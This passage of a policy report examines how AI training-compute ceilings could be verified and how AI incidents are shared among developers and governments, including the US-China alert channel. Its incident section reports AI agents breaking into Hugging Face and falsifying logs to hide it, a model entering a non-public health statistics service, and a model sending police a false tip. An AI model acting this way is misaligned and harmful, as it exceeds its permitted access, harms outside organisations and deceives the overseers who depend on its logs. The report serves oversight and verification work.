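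Belfield also recommends that recipients check whether the length of the run, the amount of computation, the amount of data and the model's expected ability are roughly in proportion, and ask questions if they aren't. This would be the V3 calculation done in advance, and it has the same weakness, because all the figures come from the developer. The comparison with ability can also make honest developers look suspicious. V3 performed better than many people expected from a run of its size, and some concluded that DeepSeek must have lied about the size.

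Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort information by who should receive it.

| Information | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs, model designs and uses | Governments |
| Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Governments, other developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards and internal risk management | Governments, other developers and independent experts |

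Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A technique for controlling a model's behaviour may be both a safeguard that everyone should know about and a trade secret, because it can also make the model more useful. They propose sharing information only with developers that contribute some themselves. The Sugar Institute's similar rule for sales statistics failed because the largest refiners had more to reveal than to learn. Kolt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not sending details of training runs to competitors, but competitors then can't spot false figures.

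Governments that receive these reports need people who can understand them, systems that can keep them secret, and the independence to act on what they learn. Kolt and colleagues expect building these abilities to take considerable time and talent. If a ministry lacks them, a developer's report may satisfy a legal duty without giving anyone a better idea of what the developer is doing.

### What the law requires

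President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main reporting laws now come from the European Union and individual American states.

| Law | Who it covers | What developers must disclose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties that normally start above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that they will; a public summary of training data; records of computation, training time and energy, on request | Duties for new models began in August 2025; the Commission's power to impose fines began in August 2026 |
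| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A public account of how they manage severe risks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

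Both state laws also require developers to report serious incidents, but neither requires them to announce a run before it starts or to say how large it was. The EU's rule comes closer, since a developer that knows its planned run will exceed the threshold must notify the Commission before the model is finished.

These laws give companies a reason to be truthful that governments writing to each other lack. California, for instance, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and can fine a company that makes them. But a company's report to its government does not oblige that government to tell anyone else. The EU's law also excludes models built solely for military use. A state-run project on secret military computers could therefore exceed a coalition's ceiling without breaking any of these reporting rules.

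### Declarations as the starting point for verification

Baker and colleagues' scheme begins with confidential reports that would include models, data and code. Developers would not willingly show these to a rival, so they would place them on secured computers that take in a lot of information but release only a short answer, such as whether a model complied with a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried related technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

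Like North Korea's plutonium figures in 1992, such a declaration gives inspectors something definite to test. Suppose a developer provides copies of its model saved at regular points during the run, together with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors can pick a stretch at random, repeat the training and see whether they get the next saved copy, within a small tolerance. If the developer falsified a share *f* of the stretches and the inspectors repeat *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about

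1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the stretches are false, repeating 20 gives a 64% chance of finding one, and repeating 60 gives about 95%.

Repeating part of a declared run can't reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors also need evidence about the rest of the computers. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each based on a different kind of evidence.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
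|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | A rival may not trust the chips' maker, and current security may be too weak |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Inspectors need new sensors and separate computers that both sides trust |
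| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Any layer, if complete, would cover all four ways described at the start of evading a ceiling, from understating a declared run to using a secret data centre. Several layers would protect the coalition if one failed. Baker and colleagues think states could start soonest with the three layers that rely on people. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

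Even a working sensor system would leave gaps. If inspectors could measure the computing done at a 290,000-chip site only to within 10%, the work of 29,000 chips could go undetected. Over 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 10^26 operations. That is a tenth of the ceiling in the quarterly letter, but enough for about 30 runs the size of V3. Whether this matters depends on how much damage a member could do with a run of that size.

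Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors first ask for an explanation when the evidence conflicts with a declaration. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they could investigate further, ask for more intrusive checks or demand a temporary halt at the data centre.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what V3 used, and would require members to declare many smaller runs and allow them to be monitored. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to operate at declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. A member would therefore have to account for the chips that could have performed a hidden run, instead of just stating that no such run existed.

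This would answer the main objection to the quarterly letter, but the rules would reach far beyond the frontier developers, because a cluster of 16 H100s is small enough for a university department to own. Inspectors would also have to find chips bought before the agreement, including any smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

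### What a size threshold misses

Even if a coalition verified every run perfectly, its ceiling on training computation could stop limiting what members can build. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a quarter of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10^26 in a year and about 6 × 10^25 in two. A member could then build a model that the ceiling was meant to prevent and truthfully declare that it had stayed far below the ceiling.

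Developers with fewer chips have a particularly strong reason to find such methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how they try to stay close to the leaders by using their computing power more efficiently, as DeepSeek did. A ceiling would give the leading developers the same reason, since better methods would become their main legal way to build more capable models.

Limiting research on efficiency would be difficult. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation their inventors had needed. For the improvements that took significant resources, the computation needed doubled each year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues would therefore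 also ban some research. But a few people can work on a new method with far fewer computers than a frontier run needs, so inspectors would have much less to look for.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can permanently prevent a dangerous ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to learn about new abilities at the frontier and prepare defences before many others can reproduce those abilities. The coalition would have to review its limit regularly, and members would need to report test results as well as the sizes of their training runs.

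A member can also stay under a compute ceiling by splitting its training into separate runs. Epoch AI estimates that R1's main reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learned from rewards for good answers, took about 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although DeepSeek's later cost figure suggests less. Adding the V3 run brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that treated each stage as a separate run would give a much smaller figure. California's law avoids this by counting the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that for the original training.

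A similar problem arises if a member spreads a run over five data centres, because each site's power use and chip count may look too small to matter. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a large collection of chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever the chips are. Inspectors applying that definition would have to know who controls each site, and a government could hide the connection between sites by using several companies.

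Some abilities can spread between models with very little training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with an earlier version of R1, to teach smaller models to reason. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the examples contained 6.4 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text used for V3. A project that small would go undetected under a ceiling on training runs. The developer of the stronger model might notice if one customer requested hundreds of thousands of worked answers, so a coalition worried about this kind of copying would need reports from the companies that serve models as well as those that train them.

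## Sharing AI incidents between companies and between governments

A training run can stay hidden for months, but an AI incident often leaves traces on other people's computers. The people affected can check the developer's account against their own records. Several incidents in 2026 give an early indication of how well this works.

### How developers reported their own incidents

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the agents hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face.

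Hugging Face could examine its own servers to find out what the agents had reached and when, but not whether OpenAI had stopped all the agents or who else they had attacked. OpenAI was better placed to answer those questions. However, a developer's own system may have falsified its logs, which can mislead both the developer and the victim even if the developer reports in good faith. They have a better chance of noticing false entries if they compare their logs.

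OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June. The company had no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That could mean that complete logs show no access, or that the logs are incomplete. The Australian operators may be able to tell which from their own records.

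Anthropic published a wider account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described Claude, Anthropic's AI model, taking unintended actions on live websites, including US government sites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That step has a real downside for the company, so it is better evidence of concern than the report's wording.

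In one of these cases, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police would have struggled to do the monitoring by victims that Dai describes, because a false tip looks much the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

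| Incident | When it happened | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | early August |
| OpenAI model enters the Australian service | June 2026 | late September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 2026 | October |

Delays this long make a disclosure nearly useless as a warning, though others can still learn from it. The last column gives dates for disclosure to the public, and a victim may be told sooner.

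Outside bodies have also reported incidents. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by models from both companies against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. When outside bodies publish such reports, developers have less to gain from not disclosing incidents themselves.

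### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to tell other developers about dangers in their models. They signed the agreement in March 2025 with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. The information they share must fall into one of three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Ways around a model's safeguards, tampering with training data |
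| Threats | Possible intruders, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; models acting autonomously |

Incidents are not a category of their own. A member could tell the others about the flaw behind an incident without mentioning the incident. The others could still fix the flaw in their own models, but they would not learn how much harm it had done.

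Recipients may use the information for nine purposes:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety guidance
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in their own systems

A member that hears about a rival's dangerous new capability may use the information to design a test for it, but not to build a better product. This limit is hard to enforce because an engineer can't forget that a technique works, and members can't see why a rival chose a particular line of research. The promise to respect the limit is therefore largely unchecked.

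The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical arrangements meant to let members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It describes the legal design only in outline, and Felstead (2025) notes in a legal analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

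In its brief of May 2026, the forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped produce practical resources against misuse, but it gave no examples. Outsiders can't tell from this how many flaws members shared, whether all six contributed or whether any model became safer. Members can test the flaws they hear about, but they can't tell what the others left out.

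The forum could make its claim easier to assess, without revealing any secrets, by publishing the number of flaws that members reported, the number that recipients reproduced, and how long the fixes took. These figures would still come from the companies, but a drop from 50 reported flaws one year to three the next would be hard to explain away.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for common causes and publish advice. The alliance, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as NVIDIA's, has more than 120 member organisations. Hugging Face helped to draft the proposal, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation, a leading member that supports open-source software,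 then invited public comments.

The draft has three deadlines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause. SAFE's staged deadlines partly meet this objection, because a company can send the first notice while it is still investigating. The public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which could allow a long delay.

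| | Forum agreement | SAFE proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Signed in March 2025 | Draft of August 2026 |
| **Participants** | Six large developers | Alliance members, which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic |
| **Subject** | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and near misses |
| **Deadlines** | None in the forum's brief | 72 hours, four business days and 30 days |
| **What the public would see** | General summaries | Preliminary reports and defensive advice |

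Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because a successful attack makes the news but nobody publishes the case of an agent that tests a boundary and fails. He also argues that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents. When an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty code to repair, so other companies need a description of what the agent did.

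OpenAI belongs to the forum and Hugging Face to the alliance. The forum's agreement covers sharing only among its six members, so it did not require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. SAFE would call for timely notice to any affected organisation, but only from companies that had joined.

### What antitrust law allows

AI developers are competitors, and American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but courts look at what the companies tell each other and what they do with it. In 1936, the US Supreme Court condemned the Sugar Institute refiners' arrangements for holding each other to announced prices but did not ban their exchange of statistics altogether.

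Felstead examines four possible concerns about cooperation between AI developers: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging competitively sensitive information. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards raises little concern on any of these. A full incident report might, because it could reveal what an unreleased model can do, when the company plans to release it and which customers are waiting for it. If a developer tells its rivals that it will delay a model for two months to repair a flaw, and they agree to hold back their own models in return, a regulator could see the arrangement as either a safety measure or an agreement to limit output.

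Companies may choose not to share incidents even when the law would allow it. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of joint safety work were allowed. Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators, or new laws modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research. In the meantime, companies can reduce the risk by reporting through a neutral body that removes prices, customer names and release dates. This makes the reports less useful, since recipients who don't know which kind of model failed may struggle to tell whether theirs has the same weakness.

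These antitrust limits concern competitors. A police department or a foreign health service does not compete with an AI developer, so antitrust law is a poor reason for the developer to delay warning either one about an incident.

### Legal duties to report, and the cases they miss

Some governments require developers to report the worst incidents. The deadlines differ widely.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
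|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

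A voluntary code of practice specifies the EU's reporting deadlines. Developers that sign it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify there because of the falsified logs. The false tip to the police and the entry into the Australian service probably would not qualify, though the public still learned of both.

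The Frontier Model Forum would keep mandatory reporting narrow. It wants to leave near misses, anomalies and other early signs to voluntary sharing, to avoid discouraging candour. It also wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as an incident. These companies know the systems best, but they also benefit from a narrow definition.

Critics can reply that voluntary systems miss the worst incidents, because companies most want to hide those. Suppose companies have 90 minor incidents and 10 severe ones in a year, and voluntarily report 60% of the minor ones and 20% of the severe ones. Recipients get 56 reports, only two of them about severe incidents. They would conclude that one incident in 28 is severe, when the true figure is one in ten.

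Now suppose a law covers only severe incidents and raises the share that companies report to 90%. Recipients then hear of nine severe incidents instead of two. If the law also makes companies nervous enough to halve their voluntary reports, recipients lose 27 reports of minor incidents. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much recipients would have learned from those 27 reports. The figures are invented, but they suggest requiring companies to report only severe incidents and giving them a protected channel for reporting the rest, as the American nuclear industry does.

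Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. The forum points out that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. A developer could report to California on the fifteenth day and still meet the state's deadline, although agents can do most of their damage within hours. Meeting that deadline also would not warn a foreign government that its hospitals may be affected next.

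### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The White House described the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both governments' statements.

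| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese government kept the ordinary term. The difference does no harm if both governments mean the same systems, but it could matter to a duty officer who has to decide whether a failure in an ordinary model is a "super intelligence" incident.

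Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given most of the further detail. Before the summit, he said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Bessent*. On 10 November he described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries.

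By 17 November neither government had publicly said which incidents would require an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If agents from one country broke into a platform like Hugging Face in the other, Triolo's trigger would require an alert and Chan's might not.

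Triolo also pointed out that before governments could warn each other about serious incidents, each would need to make its own companies report them. Under American state laws, companies report to state officials, so the federal government would need its own source or a quick way to get those reports.

Mismatched staffing has caused trouble in AI talks before. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

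The new dialogue's leaders are more senior. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up within the US-China trade talks, which they also lead. Both can reach their presidents quickly, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue along with the trade talks. In mid-November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Writing before the September agreement, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice. They suggested that each side might also commit to contacting the other about urgent events between meetings. This would require less of the governments than agreeing on red lines, but a government that received an alert would have to work out alone what it meant.

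The US-China AI dialogue had met once, during the September trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The next session was due by the end of November, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

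Bessent named a different result on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is a declaration of intent about some of the most secret systems either country has. The incident channel is more promising because whoever receives an alert can often test part of it.

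### What to believe when a rival reports an accident

Suppose a hospital network in one country stops working, and investigators trace the damage to AI agents on servers in another. The second government tells the first that one of its companies lost control of the agents during a test. That may be true, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same.

The timing of a message matters more than its wording. A government that has ordered an attack has little reason to warn the victim while the attack is still secret. Once the victim complains, that government has little to lose by calling the attack an accident. In the table below, the receiver initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely.

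| What the sender does | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Receiver's new estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns before the receiver notices | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Calls it an accident after a complaint | 40% | 56% | 42% |
| Denies involvement or says nothing | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The percentages are invented. With these figures, an early warning is strong evidence of an accident, while a late explanation slightly lowers the estimated probability of one, because an honest sender might have warned sooner.

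Now suppose the sender's companies don't have to report incidents to their government. An honest government often won't know about an accident in time, so it warns early only 10% of the time and explains late 60% of the time. An early warning then raises the estimate to only 71%, and a late explanation leaves it at about 52%. Domestic reporting rules make the channel more credible as well as faster, if the other country knows the rules work.

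The receiver can also test parts of the message.

| Claim in the alert | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|
| The agents started at a certain time from certain internet addresses | Whether its own logs match |
| They also entered other systems in the receiver's country | Whether those systems show traces |
| The company shut them down at a certain time | Whether the activity stopped then |
| They attacked organisations in third countries too | Whether those organisations confirm it |
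| Nobody intended the attack | Almost nothing from outside |

The second claim is especially useful if the receiver had not yet found those other systems. An attacker that named them would give up its access, which it would not have to do to make a false apology. The claim still isn't proof, since an attacker could name two systems and hide a third. Matching times and addresses show that the sender has accurate records, but a deliberate attacker would also have those.

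The receiver should disconnect the affected machines and look for other intrusions before it settles the question of intent, since both steps make sense whether or not the intrusion was deliberate. If the sender asks it to leave the machines running while the sender recalls its agents, the receiver should refuse unless it can independently confirm that this is safe, because an attacker would benefit from the delay.

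Retaliation requires much stronger evidence. If punishing an accident does ten times as much harm as failing to punish an attack, the receiver should retaliate only when it puts the chance of an attack above 10/11, or about 91%. In the example, its estimate after a late explanation is only 58%. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that one government could misread a technical event as an attack. Even if the receiver only half believes an alert, it has someone to question before it acts.

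A high threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to pass off attacks as accidents. Repeated incidents should make the receiver more suspicious. If three incidents in a row each bring only a late explanation, and all have the same kind of cause, the estimated probability that they were accidents falls from 50% to about 27%. A government that really has been careless three times would then need to offer more than another message. It could have the company's engineers answer the receiver's questions directly, though the company would risk revealing how its unreleased models work.

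## Adding limited checks to disclosure

A full inspection of a company's data centres would expose far more of its secrets than a few answers from its engineers. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the danger of exposing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but what it sees may also help it attack. They examine this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

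An agreement is possible only if some level of openness reassures one side without endangering the other. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could have helped where instruments couldn't distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. Both inspection figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept; neither, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, came from a seismologist. The treaty the two governments signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

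### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Records of chip use could help show that a run stayed within its declared size. The same records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a leading developer organises its research.

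Better technology only partly solves this. Satellites and sensors can replace some visits, but software that can find a hidden run in a mass of records can also find secrets in them. A member also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records using the software available in ten years. Daley describes a loop in which this risk leads the member to release less, the rival's doubts grow, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access than before.

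In a hypothetical example of how the loop could begin, a member hands over a share *a* of its computer records. The recipients insist on at least a 60% chance of detecting a breach, and the member refuses to expose more than 40% of its secrets.

| Recipients' tools | Chance of detecting a breach | Secrets exposed | Least the recipients accept | Most the member accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's software | 0.9*a* | 0.5*a* | 67% of records | 80% of records |
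| Better software | 1.0*a* | 0.8*a* | 60% of records | 50% of records |
| Better software and a filter | 1.0*a* | 0.4*a* | 60% of records | all records |

With today's software, the two sides can agree on sharing anywhere from 67% to 80% of the records. Better software lets the recipients manage with fewer records, but it exposes so much more about the member that the member offers fewer than the recipients need. The outcome would be different if detection improved faster than spying, and nobody knows whether it will for AI.

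The filter in the last row refers to what Daley calls filterability. The monitoring system would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the member could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small verification tasks. Daley still considers it conjecture that a filter could withstand a hostile government.

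### What a small audit can catch

A member can also protect its secrets by opening only a few of its records. Suppose it declares 50 training runs and has misreported five of them, perhaps by understating their size. Inspectors pick ten runs at random and examine them thoroughly. The chance that all ten are honest is

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31

The inspectors therefore have a 69% chance of finding at least one false report while seeing only a fifth of the runs. If a member gains *G* by lying and the penalty for being caught is *P*, lying leaves it worse off on average when 0.69 × *P* is greater than *G*, so *P* must exceed about 1.45 times *G*. If a member that is caught also loses what it gained, a penalty of 0.45 times *G* is enough.

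The table assumes that the member keeps its gain.

| Runs misreported | Chance of discovery with 10 audits | Penalty needed | Chance of discovery with 20 audits | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 × *G* | 40% | 2.5 × *G* |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 × *G* | 64% | 1.6 × *G* |
| 5 | 69% | 1.45 × *G* | 93% | 1.07 × *G* |
| 10 | 92% | 1.09 × *G* | almost 100% | about *G* |

Random audits work best against members that lie often. A member that lies only once, about its most important run, has an 80% chance of going undetected when inspectors audit ten runs. Inspectors could reduce this risk by always examining the largest declared runs and choosing the rest at random, though a liar would then make its biggest run look like a small one.

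These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every false report they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a member with five false reports falls from 69% to about 42%, and the penalty has to rise to 2.4 times the gain. Repeated inspections make detection more likely. If inspectors recognise every false report they examine, a member that misreports five runs in 50 every quarter has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for a year.

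None of this helps against an undeclared run. Auditing the declared list cannot find one, however many audits inspectors do, so no penalty is large enough to deter it. Inspectors need to draw their sample from a list that the member did not write, such as a list of data centres found by satellite. If a hidden run is in one of 40 known data centres and inspectors visit ten of them, they have a 25% chance of visiting the right one. They would still miss a run in a data centre that is not on that list.

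### Fixing records with digital fingerprints

A member that learns which runs the inspectors have chosen might rewrite the records before the inspectors arrive. Digital fingerprints can prevent this. The member puts each day's log through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. Changing one digit in the log produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct another file with the same string. A coalition could use two unrelated functions in case researchers break one.

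The member sends each fingerprint to the others on the day it makes the log. They can't learn anything useful about the log's contents from the fingerprint. If inspectors ask for the log six months later, they calculate its fingerprint again and compare it with the one they received. A match proves that nobody has changed the log since that day.

Two governments can use the same method to choose which runs to audit without either of them controlling the choice:

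- Each government secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 49 and attaches a long random string to it, because otherwise the other government could test all 50 possibilities.
- They exchange the fingerprints of these combinations, which commits both of them to their numbers.
- They reveal the numbers and strings, and each checks the other's fingerprint.
- They add the two numbers, divide by 50 and use the remainder to select a run.

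If either government picks its number at random, every run is equally likely to be chosen. The governments repeat the procedure until they have ten different runs. The agreement should treat a refusal to reveal a number as a breach, since a government that saw the other's number first could withhold its own to avoid a result it dislikes.

A fingerprint does not prove that the log was true to begin with, because a false log can be fingerprinted just as well as a true one. A computer that keeps no log produces no fingerprint to compare. A member could also prepare a true log and a false one, send fingerprints of both and later show whichever suited it. The coalition should therefore accept only one fingerprint for each site and day.

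Fingerprints still make lying harder, because a member has to commit to an account before it knows what evidence the others will find. Inspectors can then check that evidence against the account, as they did with North Korea's plutonium figures.

### Protecting people who report a breach

Employees may know that a log is false from the start. If *n* people know about a breach and each has a chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is

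1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person who knows has a 1% chance of disclosing, the chance that at least one does is 18% when 20 people know and 87% when 200 do. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance would raise the 18% to 33%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice they watch what happens to colleagues who speak. A government can also limit how many people know by telling most of the engineers on a secret run that they are working on something else.

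California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger inside the company or to state or federal authorities, but not an engineer who writes to a foreign government. Staff on secret state projects risk much more than their jobs. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological programme only after he had reached Britain.

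Contact with outside checkers can also be risky in private companies. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff may keep quiet even if they only suspect that Balesni is right.

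An employee's report can also be mistaken or malicious. It is most useful when inspectors use it to decide where to look, so that their conclusions don't depend on the report being true.

### Rules whose breach is easy to see

Some rules need fewer informants because anyone can see whether a member has followed them. Ronald Mitchell studied an example in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, then pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. Governments tried two ways of reducing the pollution.

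The older rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. A patrol might spot a slick from the air, but it could rarely prove how much oil the slick contained or which ship had left it, and the ship's own crew kept the records. Later rules required many tankers to have equipment such as separate tanks to keep ballast water away from the oil, or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

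Mitchell found that tankers often broke the discharge limits but almost always had the required equipment. This is a good comparison because both sets of rules applied to the same industry, and the same governments enforced them. The finding also partly answers Downs and colleagues' objection that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. Owners installed separate ballast tanks even though the tanks were expensive and brought them no profit.

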